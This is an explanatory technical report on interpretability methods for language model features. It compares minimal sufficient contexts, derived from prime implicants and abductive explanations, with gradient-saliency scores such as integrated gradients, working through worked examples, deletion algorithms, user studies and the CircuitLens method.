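# Minimal sufficient contexts and gradient saliency as explanations of language model features

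## What has to be explained when a language model feature fires

Minimal sufficient contexts and gradient saliency are two ways of explaining why a feature inside a language model responds to a particular piece of text. A feature here is a number that researchers can read from the model's internal computation at every word or word fragment it processes. The number stays at or near zero on most text but rises sharply when something in the text triggers it. A minimal sufficient context is a selection of the preceding text that is enough to produce the response, but would no longer be enough if anything were removed from it. Gradient saliency scores each piece of the text by how strongly a tiny change to it would change the response. A third approach is to delete or swap parts of the text and run the model again to see whether the feature still responds.

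Mechanistic interpretability tries to break models into components people can understand, such as features. Researchers want to use features for work such as safety auditing, which requires knowing what each one responds to. Modern models yield hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers mostly use other language models to read passages where a feature responded and write a short label for it. The label can only be right if the labeling model correctly identified what the feature responded to in those passages.

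### Tokens, layers and features

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, a model estimates the probability of each possible next token. After "The Earth revolves around the", an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model gives "sun" a high probability.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates that list, one layer at a time. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information between token positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. In GPT-style models, attention carries information only from left to right, so the computation at a token can use only that token and earlier ones.

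This literature covers three kinds of feature. The first is the neuron, a single unit of an MLP. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, studied a model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. Neurons are hard to describe because many respond to unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

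A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's numbers as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a much longer list. They hope that each latent stands for one concept. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an autoencoder that turns 3,584 numbers per token into 16,384 latents. In autoencoders of this type, typically only about one per cent of latents are nonzero on any given input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

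A transcoder also has sparse latents, but it learns to imitate what an MLP layer computes instead of reproducing its own input. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Insights* that this separates the part of an effect that depends on the text from the part that the network's weights fix. These differences matter little when explaining what made a feature respond, because a neuron, an autoencoder latent and a transcoder latent each give one number per token, the feature's activation.

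### From a graded activation to a yes/no question

Asking what caused a feature's activation is vague because activations vary in degree, but a threshold makes the question precise. Let $a(x)$ be the activation at a chosen token when the model reads text $x$, and let $\tau$ be a chosen threshold. The feature fires on $x$ exactly when $a(x) \ge \tau$. Firing is then a yes/no function of the text, and we can ask which tokens determine its value.

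Foote and colleagues set $\tau$ at half the activation in the full text, a figure they chose by trial, and Gao and colleagues kept it. If a feature reaches 6.0 in the original passage, an edited passage still makes it fire as long as the activation stays at 3.0 or more. *Neuron to Graph* later uses a different cut-off for predicting firings on new text, counting any activation above half the highest value observed for that neuron in the dataset. The relative threshold tests whether an edit preserved a response, while the fixed one tests whether the response was strong in the first place, so a feature can meet one threshold without meeting the other.

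A threshold discards differences in activation strength. If the threshold is 3.0, a token that raises the activation from 4.0 to 6.0 has no effect on whether the feature counts as firing. For sparse autoencoder latents, this loss may be small. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, point out that such latents are active in fewer than 0.01% of the relevant contexts, so knowing whether a latent is active captures most of the information in its value.

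Answering the question requires three more choices, which a real example can illustrate. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that activates at the end of the phrase "don't stop" or "can't stop". Suppose it fires in the sentence "Whatever happens, don't stop".

The pivot is the token at which one reads the activation, here "stop". Foote and colleagues use the token with the highest activation in the passage as the pivot. The context is every token before the pivot, here "Whatever happens, don't". An explanation selects some of these tokens.

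Leaving a token out requires a replacement rule, which specifies what the model reads instead. *Neuron to Graph* uses three rules at different stages. It cuts everything to the left of some point, overwrites single tokens with a meaningless padding token, and swaps tokens for plausible alternatives proposed by a smaller language model, DistilBERT. These rules can give different results. Cutting "Whatever happens," also moves "don't stop" to the start of the text, and a feature that is sensitive to position might react to the move rather than to the missing words. Gao and colleagues check for this by inserting a padding token at the front and looking at whether the activation changes. A claim that "don't" is enough to make the feature fire is therefore incomplete without a replacement rule for the other tokens.

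### The feature labelled "stop"

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for neurons and then scored the explanations. Leo Gao, a member of the team, discovered the "don't stop" neuron during this project and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad. An explanation that covers every instance of "stop" gets a high score for this neuron, even though the neuron doesn't fire on "stop" in "bus stop".

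The scoring method explains part of the failure. It uses a model to predict activations from the label, then compares the predictions with the real activations on passages that either activate the feature strongly or come from the corpus at random. In the strongly activating passages, "stop" follows "don't" or "can't", so the broad label "stop" is accurate there. The word rarely occurs in the random passages, so they rarely reveal the label's errors. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI described this bias in terms of recall, the share of real firings that a label covers, and precision, the share of the label's predictions that are real firings. The label "stop" has high recall and low precision. A label such as "stop after don't" has the opposite problem, because it is precise but misses "won't stop".

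The failure also comes partly from what the label-writer sees. Pipelines mark the tokens where the feature's activation is high, and here that is "stop". Attention carries information from "don't" to the next position, so "don't" can affect the activation on "stop" even if the feature is inactive on "don't" itself. Someone reading the whole passage therefore sees one marked token and dozens of unmarked ones, with no sign of which unmarked ones mattered.

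Golimblevskaia and colleagues give a harder case, a transcoder latent in layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. It fires on many kinds of entities, in passages with no clear common pattern. When the researchers isolated the tokens that contributed most through attention, they found that the text had already mentioned the entity or introduced it with a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

Some features need no context to activate. EleutherAI looked for them by placing an activating token among 19 random ones and checking whether the feature still activated. A substantial share of features in the early layers of GPT-2 did. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tried to describe transcoder latents purely by the tokens that activate them, and found descriptions that held up for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share of remaining latents is a rough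 estimate of how often context matters, and probably an overestimate, since the search for a token can fail for other reasons.

A feature can fire on only a few different tokens and still depend on the context around them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that, depending on model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of top-ranked features draw more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens. The "don't stop" neuron would be extremely concentrated by this measure, but it still depends on the word before. Finding out whether the context mattered therefore requires changing the context, not just counting the tokens a feature fires on.

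### How description pipelines show the evidence

Nearly all current pipelines show a fixed window of text with the activation marked in some way. Paulo and colleagues give the model that writes their labels 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens emphasised and their activation strengths listed after each passage. They expect this to miss features that depend on longer text, and leave those for later work.

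In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) needed reliable labels as training data, so they had a language model judge existing labels against up to 12 passages per feature in this format. Each passage includes up to 18 tokens on either side of the token with the highest activation. Double square brackets mark that peak token, and angled quotation marks enclose any stretch where the activation reaches at least 60% of the peak. Up to half of the passage comes after the peak token and cannot have caused its activation, so the judge's instructions have to include a warning about this. Tokens before the peak token are marked only if their own activation reaches the 60% threshold, so the markings don't show which of them caused the peak. If the deciding word is 30 tokens before the peak token, the passage doesn't include it.

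Other pipelines from the same year differ more in their settings than in their approach. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses 32 tokens centred on the peak and converts activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses 64-token windows and reports that the strongest passages for a latent are often nearly identical, which biases the label-writer towards their shared wording. Near-copies are also poor evidence of what makes the latent fire, because every word they share is an equally good candidate for the cause.

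Meng and colleagues manually inspected 200 randomly chosen latents of a Gemma 3 autoencoder. For 155, the top passages showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the existing label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22.

Kim and colleagues had three experts sort all 16,384 latents of a Gemma-2-9B autoencoder into diagnostic categories. One category, "Missed Context", covers labels that leave out a shared topic, domain or tone, and the experts' totals for it were 731, 243 and 590. These totals are weak evidence because each expert assigned the category by hand to only two or three latents, and a classifier extended the judgement to the rest. Each expert's session also ended with over 7,000 latents classed as noise, meaning that their passages had no coherent pattern. Some of these may be noise, but the Gemma-2-2B latent that fires on already mentioned entities also looked patternless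 until someone isolated the tokens that made it fire. Readers who see only whole passages can't distinguish the two cases. One of the experts asked for a way to type in their own text and see whether the latent fired.

### Three views of what an explanation should deliver

One approach requires an explanation to guarantee the result. It follows the abductive explanations used in logic-based work on classifiers. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a set of inputs that fixes the result however the remaining inputs change, and from which no input can be removed without losing that guarantee. For the "don't stop" neuron, "don't" would qualify if the neuron kept firing at "stop" no matter what text replaced "Whatever happens,". This approach is appealing because the reader knows exactly what an explanation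 guarantees.

Another approach scores tokens with gradients. The derivative of the activation with respect to a token's embedding measures how sensitive the feature is to that token, and a single backward pass computes the derivatives for all tokens. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) traces importance in this way from autoencoder latents back through the model to the input. Keeping the high-scoring tokens and hiding the rest gives a short explanation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues similarly use contributions through attention, keeping the statistical outliers, masking the other tokens and showing the label-writer only what is left. This takes little enough compute to run on very many features, but a high score does not by itself establish that the retained tokens would make the feature fire.

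The remaining view is experimental. Foote and colleagues start from the pivot and add tokens to its left until the activation reaches half its original value. Gao and colleagues likewise look for the shortest ending of the text that still activates the latent. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) applies the same logic to a model's answers, removing chosen tokens from the input and measuring how much the output changes. Every result comes from running the model, so it holds for the texts tested but not necessarily for others.

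Five points divide these views:

- how much computation it takes to find a minimal sufficient context, and whether anyone can afford it on long passages;
- which replacement texts an explanation must survive, from a row of padding tokens to any wording at all;
- whether saliency scores reflect what the model has learned, which researchers test by randomising its weights or training labels and checking that the scores change;
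- which method picks out the better tokens when experiments compare them on the same features;
- whether a guarantee of sufficiency is something one can prove for a network the size of a language model, or only estimate by sampling.

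## The case for minimal sufficient contexts

The demand for a guarantee comes from logic. People who want this guarantee treat a model with a yes/no output as a function of its inputs and explain an output by finding a few inputs that guarantee it whatever the other inputs are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary journal that uses software to reject papers. The editor tells an author that the software rejected the paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and would have done so regardless of the paper's other properties. The author knows from this that better content or more references would not have changed the decision.

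### From prime implicants to sufficient reasons

The idea behind minimal sufficient contexts is older than modern machine learning. An implicant of a logical formula is a combination of input values that makes the formula true whatever the other inputs are. An implicant is prime if dropping any of its values stops it from being an implicant. AI researchers had long used prime implicants to diagnose faulty devices.

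In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) used prime implicants to explain individual decisions. They converted probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams with identical outputs, then searched for the prime implicants that matched the case being explained, which they called PI-explanations.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same objects through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain an observation. Here the observation is the model's prediction, the hypotheses are the input values, and the background theory is the model itself, written as a set of constraints. The input values in an abductive explanation, together with these constraints, logically imply the prediction.

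Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed these objects sufficient reasons, and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats the three names as synonyms. Their main example is a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of an earlier application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but does not have high grades. The exam and the earlier application are one sufficient reason for admitting him, and the exam and the work experience are the other. The exam and high grades also form a prime implicant, but it can't explain this decision because Greg doesn't have high grades.

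### Three kinds of sufficiency

A classifier's decision and a feature's firing are both yes/no functions of the input, so the definitions for classifiers apply to features with small changes. The requirement that the label stay the same becomes a requirement that the activation at the pivot stay at or above the threshold $\tau$.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three kinds of sufficiency by what happens to the inputs outside the explanation. Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the context and $S$ the set of positions whose tokens one keeps. Write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for the context that has its original tokens at the positions in $S$ and the tokens of another text $z$ everywhere else. Adapted to features, the definitions are:

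- $S$ is padding-sufficient if $a(x_S; p_{\bar S}) \ge \tau$, where $p$ has the padding token at every position.
- $S$ is strictly sufficient if $a(x_S; z_{\bar S}) \ge \tau$ for every $z$ in a stated set $B$. The set $B$ lists the tokens allowed at each position, always including the original one.
- $S$ is δ-sufficient if $\Pr_{z \sim D}[a(z) \ge \tau \mid z_S = x_S] \ge \delta$, where $D$ is a stated distribution over contexts.

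An invented feature shows how far these can come apart. Take the sentence "The dog beside the tree gave a loud bark", with "bark" as the pivot. Suppose the feature fires if "dog" is in the context, unless "tree" is there without "loud". No other word affects it. As a formula, it fires when

$$\text{dog} \wedge (\neg\text{tree} \vee \text{loud}).$$

Each of the three words is either present or absent (replaced by padding). For strict sufficiency, $B$ contains every combination of present and absent words. For δ-sufficiency, each word outside $S$ is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The table gives the result for every choice of $S$.

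| Words kept | Padding-sufficient | Strictly sufficient | Probability of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 3/8 |
| dog | yes | no | 3/4 |
| tree | no | no | 1/4 |
| loud | no | no | 1/2 |
| dog, tree | no | no | 1/2 |
| dog, loud | yes | yes | 1 |
| tree, loud | no | no | 1/2 |
| dog, tree, loud | yes | yes | 1 |

The set {dog} is padding-sufficient because padding removes both "loud" and "tree", and without "tree" nothing suppresses the feature. It is not strictly sufficient, because the feature is inactive in a context with "dog" and "tree" but no "loud". Keeping "loud" rules out that context. Every strictly sufficient set must contain both "dog" and "loud", so {dog, loud} is the only minimal one.

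With only "dog" kept, the other two words have four equally likely combinations, and the feature fires on three of them. So {dog} is δ-sufficient for any δ up to 3/4. Keeping "tree" as well lowers the probability to 1/2, because the feature then fires only if "loud" is also present. Adding a true fact about the text can therefore make an explanation worse under this definition. The same happens with padding, where {dog} is sufficient but {dog, tree} isn't.

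Strict sufficiency has the advantage of being monotonic, meaning that if a set is strictly sufficient, so is every set that contains it. This is because keeping more tokens can only shorten the list of texts on which the feature has to fire. The deletion algorithm below depends on monotonicity.

A stricter version of the padding test lies between these definitions. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) calls an explanation deletion sufficient if the output stays the same on every partial input between the explanation and the full input. Common practice is to check only the explanation itself. For the "bark" feature, {dog} passes the common check but isn't deletion sufficient, because the output changes on {dog, tree}, which is between {dog} and the full text. The stricter test can still be too easy to pass. Deleting parts of a graph without cycles never creates one, so a single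 node is a deletion sufficient explanation of why the graph has no cycles.

Padding and strict sufficiency differ because some words, such as "tree", suppress the feature. Shih and colleagues proved a version of this for classifiers. They compared PI-explanations with a second kind, found by switching off as many positive inputs as possible without changing the decision, much as padding does. The shortest explanations of the two kinds are the same in a monotone classifier, where switching an input on can never change the decision from yes to no.

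In one case study, a classifier used 16 votes in the US House of Representatives to predict that a member was a Republican. Three yes-votes were enough to keep the prediction when every other vote was a "no", but the shortest explanation needed nine votes when the others could take any value.

### Finding a minimal set by deletion

A sufficient set is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, and smallest if no sufficient set has fewer tokens. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but the reverse doesn't hold. In another admissions example from Shih and colleagues, an applicant has work experience, good grades, a pass in the entrance exam and no earlier application. Work experience and good grades together guarantee admission. The exam pass and the lack of an earlier application also guarantee it when combined with either work experience or good grades. All three sets are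 subset-minimal, but only the pair is smallest.

Ignatiev and colleagues find a subset-minimal set with a simple deletion algorithm. For a feature, it works as follows:

1. Start with all the context tokens.
2. Take the tokens one at a time, in any order, and check whether the current set would still be sufficient without that token.
3. If it would, drop the token for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Stop after one pass through the context.

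For strict sufficiency, one pass always finds a minimal sufficient context. Let $S$ be the set that remains at the end. It is sufficient because the full context is sufficient and the algorithm only accepts deletions that preserve sufficiency. Suppose some proper subset $T$ of $S$ were sufficient, and let $i$ be a token in $S$ but not in $T$. When the algorithm checked $i$, the current set $C$ contained $S$. The algorithm kept $i$, so $C \setminus \{i\}$ was not sufficient. But $C \setminus \{i\}$ contains $T$, and every set that contains a strictly sufficient set is itself strictly sufficient. This is a contradiction, so no such $T$ exists.

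The algorithm makes one check per context token, although a single strict check can require a great deal of computation. The order in which it tries deletions can affect which minimal set it finds. For the applicant above, if it tries to drop work experience first, it finds a set of three facts rather than the pair.

The proof fails for padding, because there a larger set can be worse than a smaller one. Suppose one tries "loud", then "tree", then "dog" on the "bark" feature:

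- Without "loud", the remaining words are "dog" and "tree". The feature doesn't fire, so "loud" stays.
- Without "tree", the remaining words are "dog" and "loud". The feature fires, so "tree" goes.
- Without "dog", only "loud" remains. The feature doesn't fire, so "dog" stays.

The result is {dog, loud}, although {dog} alone is padding-sufficient. The algorithm checked "loud" only once, while "tree" was still in the text.

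A second pass would fix this case, but more passes don't always help. Darwiche and Hirth describe a function that is true when $Z$ holds and $X$ and $Y$ are either both true or both false. If all three are true, changing any one of them makes the function false, but changing $X$ and $Y$ together leaves it true. If a feature followed this rule, the deletion algorithm under padding would keep all three words however many passes it made, although $Z$ alone is padding-sufficient.

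Probabilistic sufficiency has the same problem. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) analyses a more careful version of repeated deletion, which always drops the input whose removal lowers the probability least. This version solves the "bark" example with δ = 0.7 by dropping "tree" and then "loud", but the paper proves that it does not always find a subset-minimal set. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that repeated deletion works for δ-sufficiency if the model is monotone. A language model feature that some words can suppress is not monotone.

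### The first transfer to language

In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) computed explanations with provable guarantees for neural networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. Each word is assigned a penalty, and an optimal robust explanation is the set of words with the lowest total penalty that keeps the prediction the same under every allowed change to the other words. If all words have the same penalty, this is a smallest strictly sufficient set.

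They defined the allowed changes in two ways, both in the space of word embeddings. The first is a ball of radius ε around each word's embedding. The second is the smallest box that contains the $k$ nearest word embeddings. The box also contains many points that don't correspond to any word, so the guarantee covers more than real substitutions.

One of the two algorithms collects counterexamples. It proposes a set of words to keep and passes it to a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The verifier either confirms that the set is sufficient or returns a changed text with a different prediction. Any correct explanation must include at least one of the words that changed in that text, since otherwise the change would still be allowed. The algorithm then proposes the smallest set that includes at least one changed word from every counterexample so far.

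On the "bark" feature, the algorithm would start by proposing the empty set. Suppose the verifier returns the original text without "dog". The algorithm then proposes {dog}, and the verifier returns the text with "dog" and "tree" but without "loud". The next proposal is {dog, loud}, which the verifier confirms. No smaller set can work, because it would leave out "dog" or "loud" and so allow one of the two counterexamples. La Malfa and colleagues found that this method often had trouble finishing on their networks, so they added a search for counterexamples that change very few words, which narrow the options faster. Their other algorithm finds the largest set of words that can vary freely and keeps the rest.

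The networks were small even for 2021, with at most six layers, at most 20,000 parameters, and only five dimensions per word embedding. The researchers explained 40 texts from each of three datasets, with between 10 and 100 words per text. When ε-balls were increased from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.1, the reported explanation length rose from 5 words to 7.5, and the faster algorithm's running time rose from about 8 seconds to about 42 minutes. Both length and time varied widely between texts.

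Some of the explanations exposed faults in the classifiers. One network's prediction for "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida" had no robust explanation without the name "Derrida". La Malfa and colleagues count this as bias, because a person's name should not decide whether a review is positive. A single explanation or a list of scores cannot establish this bias, because that requires showing that no set of words without the name is a robust explanation.

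### Why supporters want a guarantee

One counterexample can refute a claim of strict sufficiency, such as the claim that "dog" and "loud" keep a feature firing whatever the other words are. By contrast, an importance score of 0.4 for "dog" implies no prediction about a new text. *Unifying Formal Explanations* similarly argues that sufficient reasons directly show what is enough to justify a prediction.

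A sufficient set can also be read as a rule, which makes it clearer where the explanation applies. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that judges "This movie is not bad" to be positive. LIME, an earlier method that fits a linear model around one input, gives "not" a positive weight here. A reader might then expect "not" to count as positive in other sentences, which would be wrong for "not good". An anchor is what this report calls a δ-sufficient set. It is a rule that preserves the prediction with high probability (95% in the paper's experiments) when the other words are replaced at random. The anchor {not, bad} applies only to sentences that contain both words.

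Ribeiro and colleagues tested the two formats on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw a model's predictions with LIME explanations or anchors, then predicted its output on new cases. They were asked to predict only when very confident and could otherwise answer "I don't know". Two of the four tasks used tabular personal data, one about income and one about re-arrest after prison. The other two used questions about an image. The table shows the results after one explanation.

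| Task | Correct when answering: LIME / anchors | Cases answered: LIME / anchors | Seconds per prediction: LIME / anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% / 100.0% | 89.2% / 43.1% | 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Re-arrest | 98.1% / 97.8% | 55.4% / 24.6% | 24.6 / 14.4 |
| First image | 57.5% / 93.0% | 71.5% / 31.9% | 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Second image | 76.3% / 98.9% | 54.2% / 27.3% | 11.1 / 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster on every task and much more accurate on three of the four, but they answered about half as often. On the income task, the figures work out to about 61 right and 28 wrong answers per 100 cases with LIME, and 43 right and none wrong with anchors. Anchors mainly helped students recognise when they didn't know the answer. With a second explanation, students were slightly more accurate with LIME on the income task (89.9% against 87.4%) and much more accurate with anchors on the re-arrest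 task (95.8% against 72.9%). Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

This is good evidence that people apply short rules more reliably than linear weights. It is weaker evidence about features, because the students predicted a model's final answers and the comparison didn't include gradient scores. The students' task is still relevant, since a good feature label should let a reader predict where the feature fires.

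La Malfa and colleagues also measured how often anchors, which are probabilistic rules, meet the strict standard for text classifiers, using boxes around the nearest 15 or 25 words. The anchors preserved the prediction in at least 97% of random samples on average, but on film reviews only 12.5% were strictly sufficient for one type of network and none were for another. On tweets, the shares were 7.5% and 5.4%. Some failures may occur only at points in the box that no real word occupies. La Malfa and colleagues note that anchors were never meant to give this guarantee, and they use their own method to find the fewest extra words that would make an anchor strictly sufficient.

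### Many minimal sets, and long ones

One objection is that a firing can have many minimal explanations. Shih and colleagues found 30 PI-explanations for the single voting record described above. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that the number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for decision trees. The same could happen with text. If a feature fires whenever at least 10 of 20 related words are present, and a passage contains all 20, then each of the 184,756 possible choices of 10 words is a smallest sufficient set.

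The deletion algorithm returns only one of these sets, and which one depends on an arbitrary deletion order. Ignatiev and colleagues found this with a network that recognised handwritten digits. When they tried removing pixels in order from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels from the bottom of the image. They called this logically correct but unlikely to satisfy some users. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave a more natural-looking result. A label-writer who saw only one of these sets could easily mistake the effect of the deletion order for a property of the model.

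Darwiche and Hirth answer this objection by combining the sets. Their complete reason for a decision joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and either applied before or has work experience. They call a fact necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. Changing one necessary fact and nothing else always changes the decision. The "bark" example has only one minimal strict set, so "dog" and "loud" are both necessary, and removing either one alone stops the feature from firing. Removing "loud" and "tree" together doesn't, because the feature then fires for a different reason, the presence of "dog" without "tree". Complete reasons avoid choosing one set arbitrarily, but they can be as long as the list of sets they combine.

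The other main objection is that strict explanations are often too long to be useful. Ignatiev and colleagues explained small networks with between 9 and 32 inputs, and a subset-minimal explanation kept 60.5% of the inputs on average. On the digit images, it kept about 64% of the 784 pixels. The smallest explanations were only a little shorter where they could compute them, averaging 52.6% of the inputs on the smaller datasets. They found no smallest explanation for any digit image within an hour. For text, La Malfa and colleagues report that the smallest explanation for "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was already the entire review at ε = 0.1. They expect that allowing any replacement word would usually have the same effect.

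Supporters can reply that a long explanation is sometimes the correct one. If small changes to any word in a review can flip the prediction, then the model is sensitive to every word, and a shorter list would hide that. Length also depends on the model. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the congressional votes and explained their predictions for the same Republican member. These explanations needed only three to five votes, compared with at least nine for the classifier of Shih and colleagues.

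Sufficient sets also tend to be long when the model is close to changing its answer. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a person whose predicted probability of a high income was only 57%, where the anchor needed nine conditions. This may be less of a problem for features than for classifiers, because the threshold for a feature can be set well below its activation on the full text. *Neuron to Graph* sets it at half that activation.

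The usual way to shorten an explanation is to accept a probability below 1 or to allow fewer replacements. In the "bark" example, lowering δ from 1 to 0.7 shortens the explanation from two words to one. But the feature will then sometimes fail to activate even when the explanation's words are present, and one pass of deletion no longer guarantees a minimal set.

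## The case for gradient saliency

Strictly sufficient contexts can be long and slow to find. Gradient saliency is faster but doesn't guarantee sufficiency. It scores the whole text, whatever its length, with one forward pass to compute the activation and one backward pass to compute its derivatives. The deletion algorithm needs a separate run of the model for each token, even with the quick padding test.

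Scores also keep the differences in activation strength that a firing threshold discards, and signed scores can mark words that suppress the feature.

A third advantage is that researchers can follow derivatives through the model's parts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced them for a transcoder latent in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on variants of the word "all". In "The team completed all", the largest contributions to it came from the embedding of "all" (8.91) and from a latent in layer 18 (8.03). The layer-18 latent received 60.67 from the embedding of "all" and 8.39 from its next strongest source. So the word reaches the layer-20 latent both directly and through an earlier latent that detects it. A list of sufficient tokens would include "all" but wouldn't reveal either route.

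### Three formulas for scoring tokens

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $a(e)$ be the feature's activation at the pivot when the model reads the embeddings $e = (e_1, \dots, e_n)$. The three most common scores are:

- **Gradient norm:** $\left\lVert \frac{\partial a}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$. This is the activation's sensitivity to a tiny change in the token's embedding, in whichever direction matters most. It is never negative, so it can't separate words that support the feature from words that suppress it.
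- **Gradient times input:** $e_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial e_i}$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero.
- **Integrated gradients:** $(e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial a}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$. Here $e'$ is a baseline, such as all zeros or a row of padding tokens. The formula averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real text.

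For a sparse autoencoder latent, the derivative has two parts. If $x$ stands for the layer's numbers at the pivot, then

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial e_i}.$$

The first factor comes from the autoencoder and the second from the language model. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* uses this split to study the two stages separately, applying six attribution methods at each.

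Integrated gradients have a useful property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to exactly $a(e) - a(e')$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the chain rule gives the activation's rate of change as a sum with one term per token. Integrating each term gives that token's score, so the scores add up to the total change. If "don't" has a score of 2.0, it accounts for 2.0 units of the activation's rise above the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that gradient times input has this property only for linear models. They report that integrated gradients usually use 20 to 300 points along the line. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, which takes much more computation than a single gradient, but the number of passes doesn't grow with the length of the text.

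*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) compared the two approaches on an LSTM, an older type of language model. The model read "the shareholders claimed more" and gave the next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307. The table shows how each approach scored the four words.

| Method | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |
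| Gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |

Integrated gradients give most of the credit to "more", which often precedes "than" in English, and the scores add up to about 0.532. The plain gradients are all close to zero, and the one for "more" is slightly negative.

### From scores to a short explanation

Saliency truncation turns a list of scores into an explanation by keeping the high-scoring tokens and hiding the rest. There are three common ways to choose the cut-off.

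Top-k selection keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the five with the highest scores. It returns five tokens even if the feature depends on one word or on twelve. A fixed threshold keeps every token that scores above a set value. Thresholds work best with integrated gradients, whose scores have the same units as the activation.

The third option is an outlier test. It computes each token's z-score, the number of standard deviations its score is above the average, and keeps tokens with unusually high values, so the number kept can vary from text to text. However, the test is suitable only when few tokens matter. Suppose $m$ of $n$ tokens share the same high score and the others score zero. Each high scorer then has a z-score of $\sqrt{(n-m)/m}$. One important token among 100 has a z-score of about 9.9, but 20 equally important tokens among 100 each have a z-score of only 2. A cut-off of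 3 would keep the single token but discard all 20.

None of these rules ensures that the remaining tokens are sufficient to activate the feature. Suppose a feature's activation is the product of three word indicators, each 1 if its word is present and 0 otherwise. When all three words are present, integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each word a score of 1/3. Any two words then account for two-thirds of the activation, but replacing the other word with padding reduces the activation to zero. The completeness property guarantees that the scores sum to the activation, but not that a high-scoring subset of words would activate the feature.

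### CircuitLens

The main current example of saliency truncation for features is CircuitLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues used to find the pattern behind their latent for already mentioned entities. For each transcoder latent, it samples 100 passages across the whole range of activation strengths, so that common weak activations don't crowd out rare strong ones. The passages are single sentences, so it can't find a trigger in an earlier sentence.

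CircuitLens then scores each earlier token separately for every attention head, one of the parallel units that carry information between positions. For pivot $t$, earlier token $s$ and head $h$, the score is

$$c_h(s) = A_h(t,s)\,\big(W_h^{\top} f\big) \cdot r_s.$$

Here $r_s$ is the model's list of numbers at token $s$ just before the head's layer, and $A_h(t,s)$ is the weight that the head gives to $s$ when it updates the pivot. The matrix $W_h$ transforms what the head reads, and $f$ is the direction in the model's numbers that the latent detects. The score is high if the head gives $s$ a large weight and the information it brings from $s$ points along $f$.

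The calculation treats the attention weights as constants. The head's output is then a linear function of $r_s$, so $c_h(s)$ is gradient times input along that route, with no approximation error. However, a word gets no credit for changing where the head attends. If "not" matters only because it makes the pivot attend to a later word, the later word gets the whole score. Credit can also go to the wrong token because $r_s$ may already contain information that earlier layers moved there from other words.

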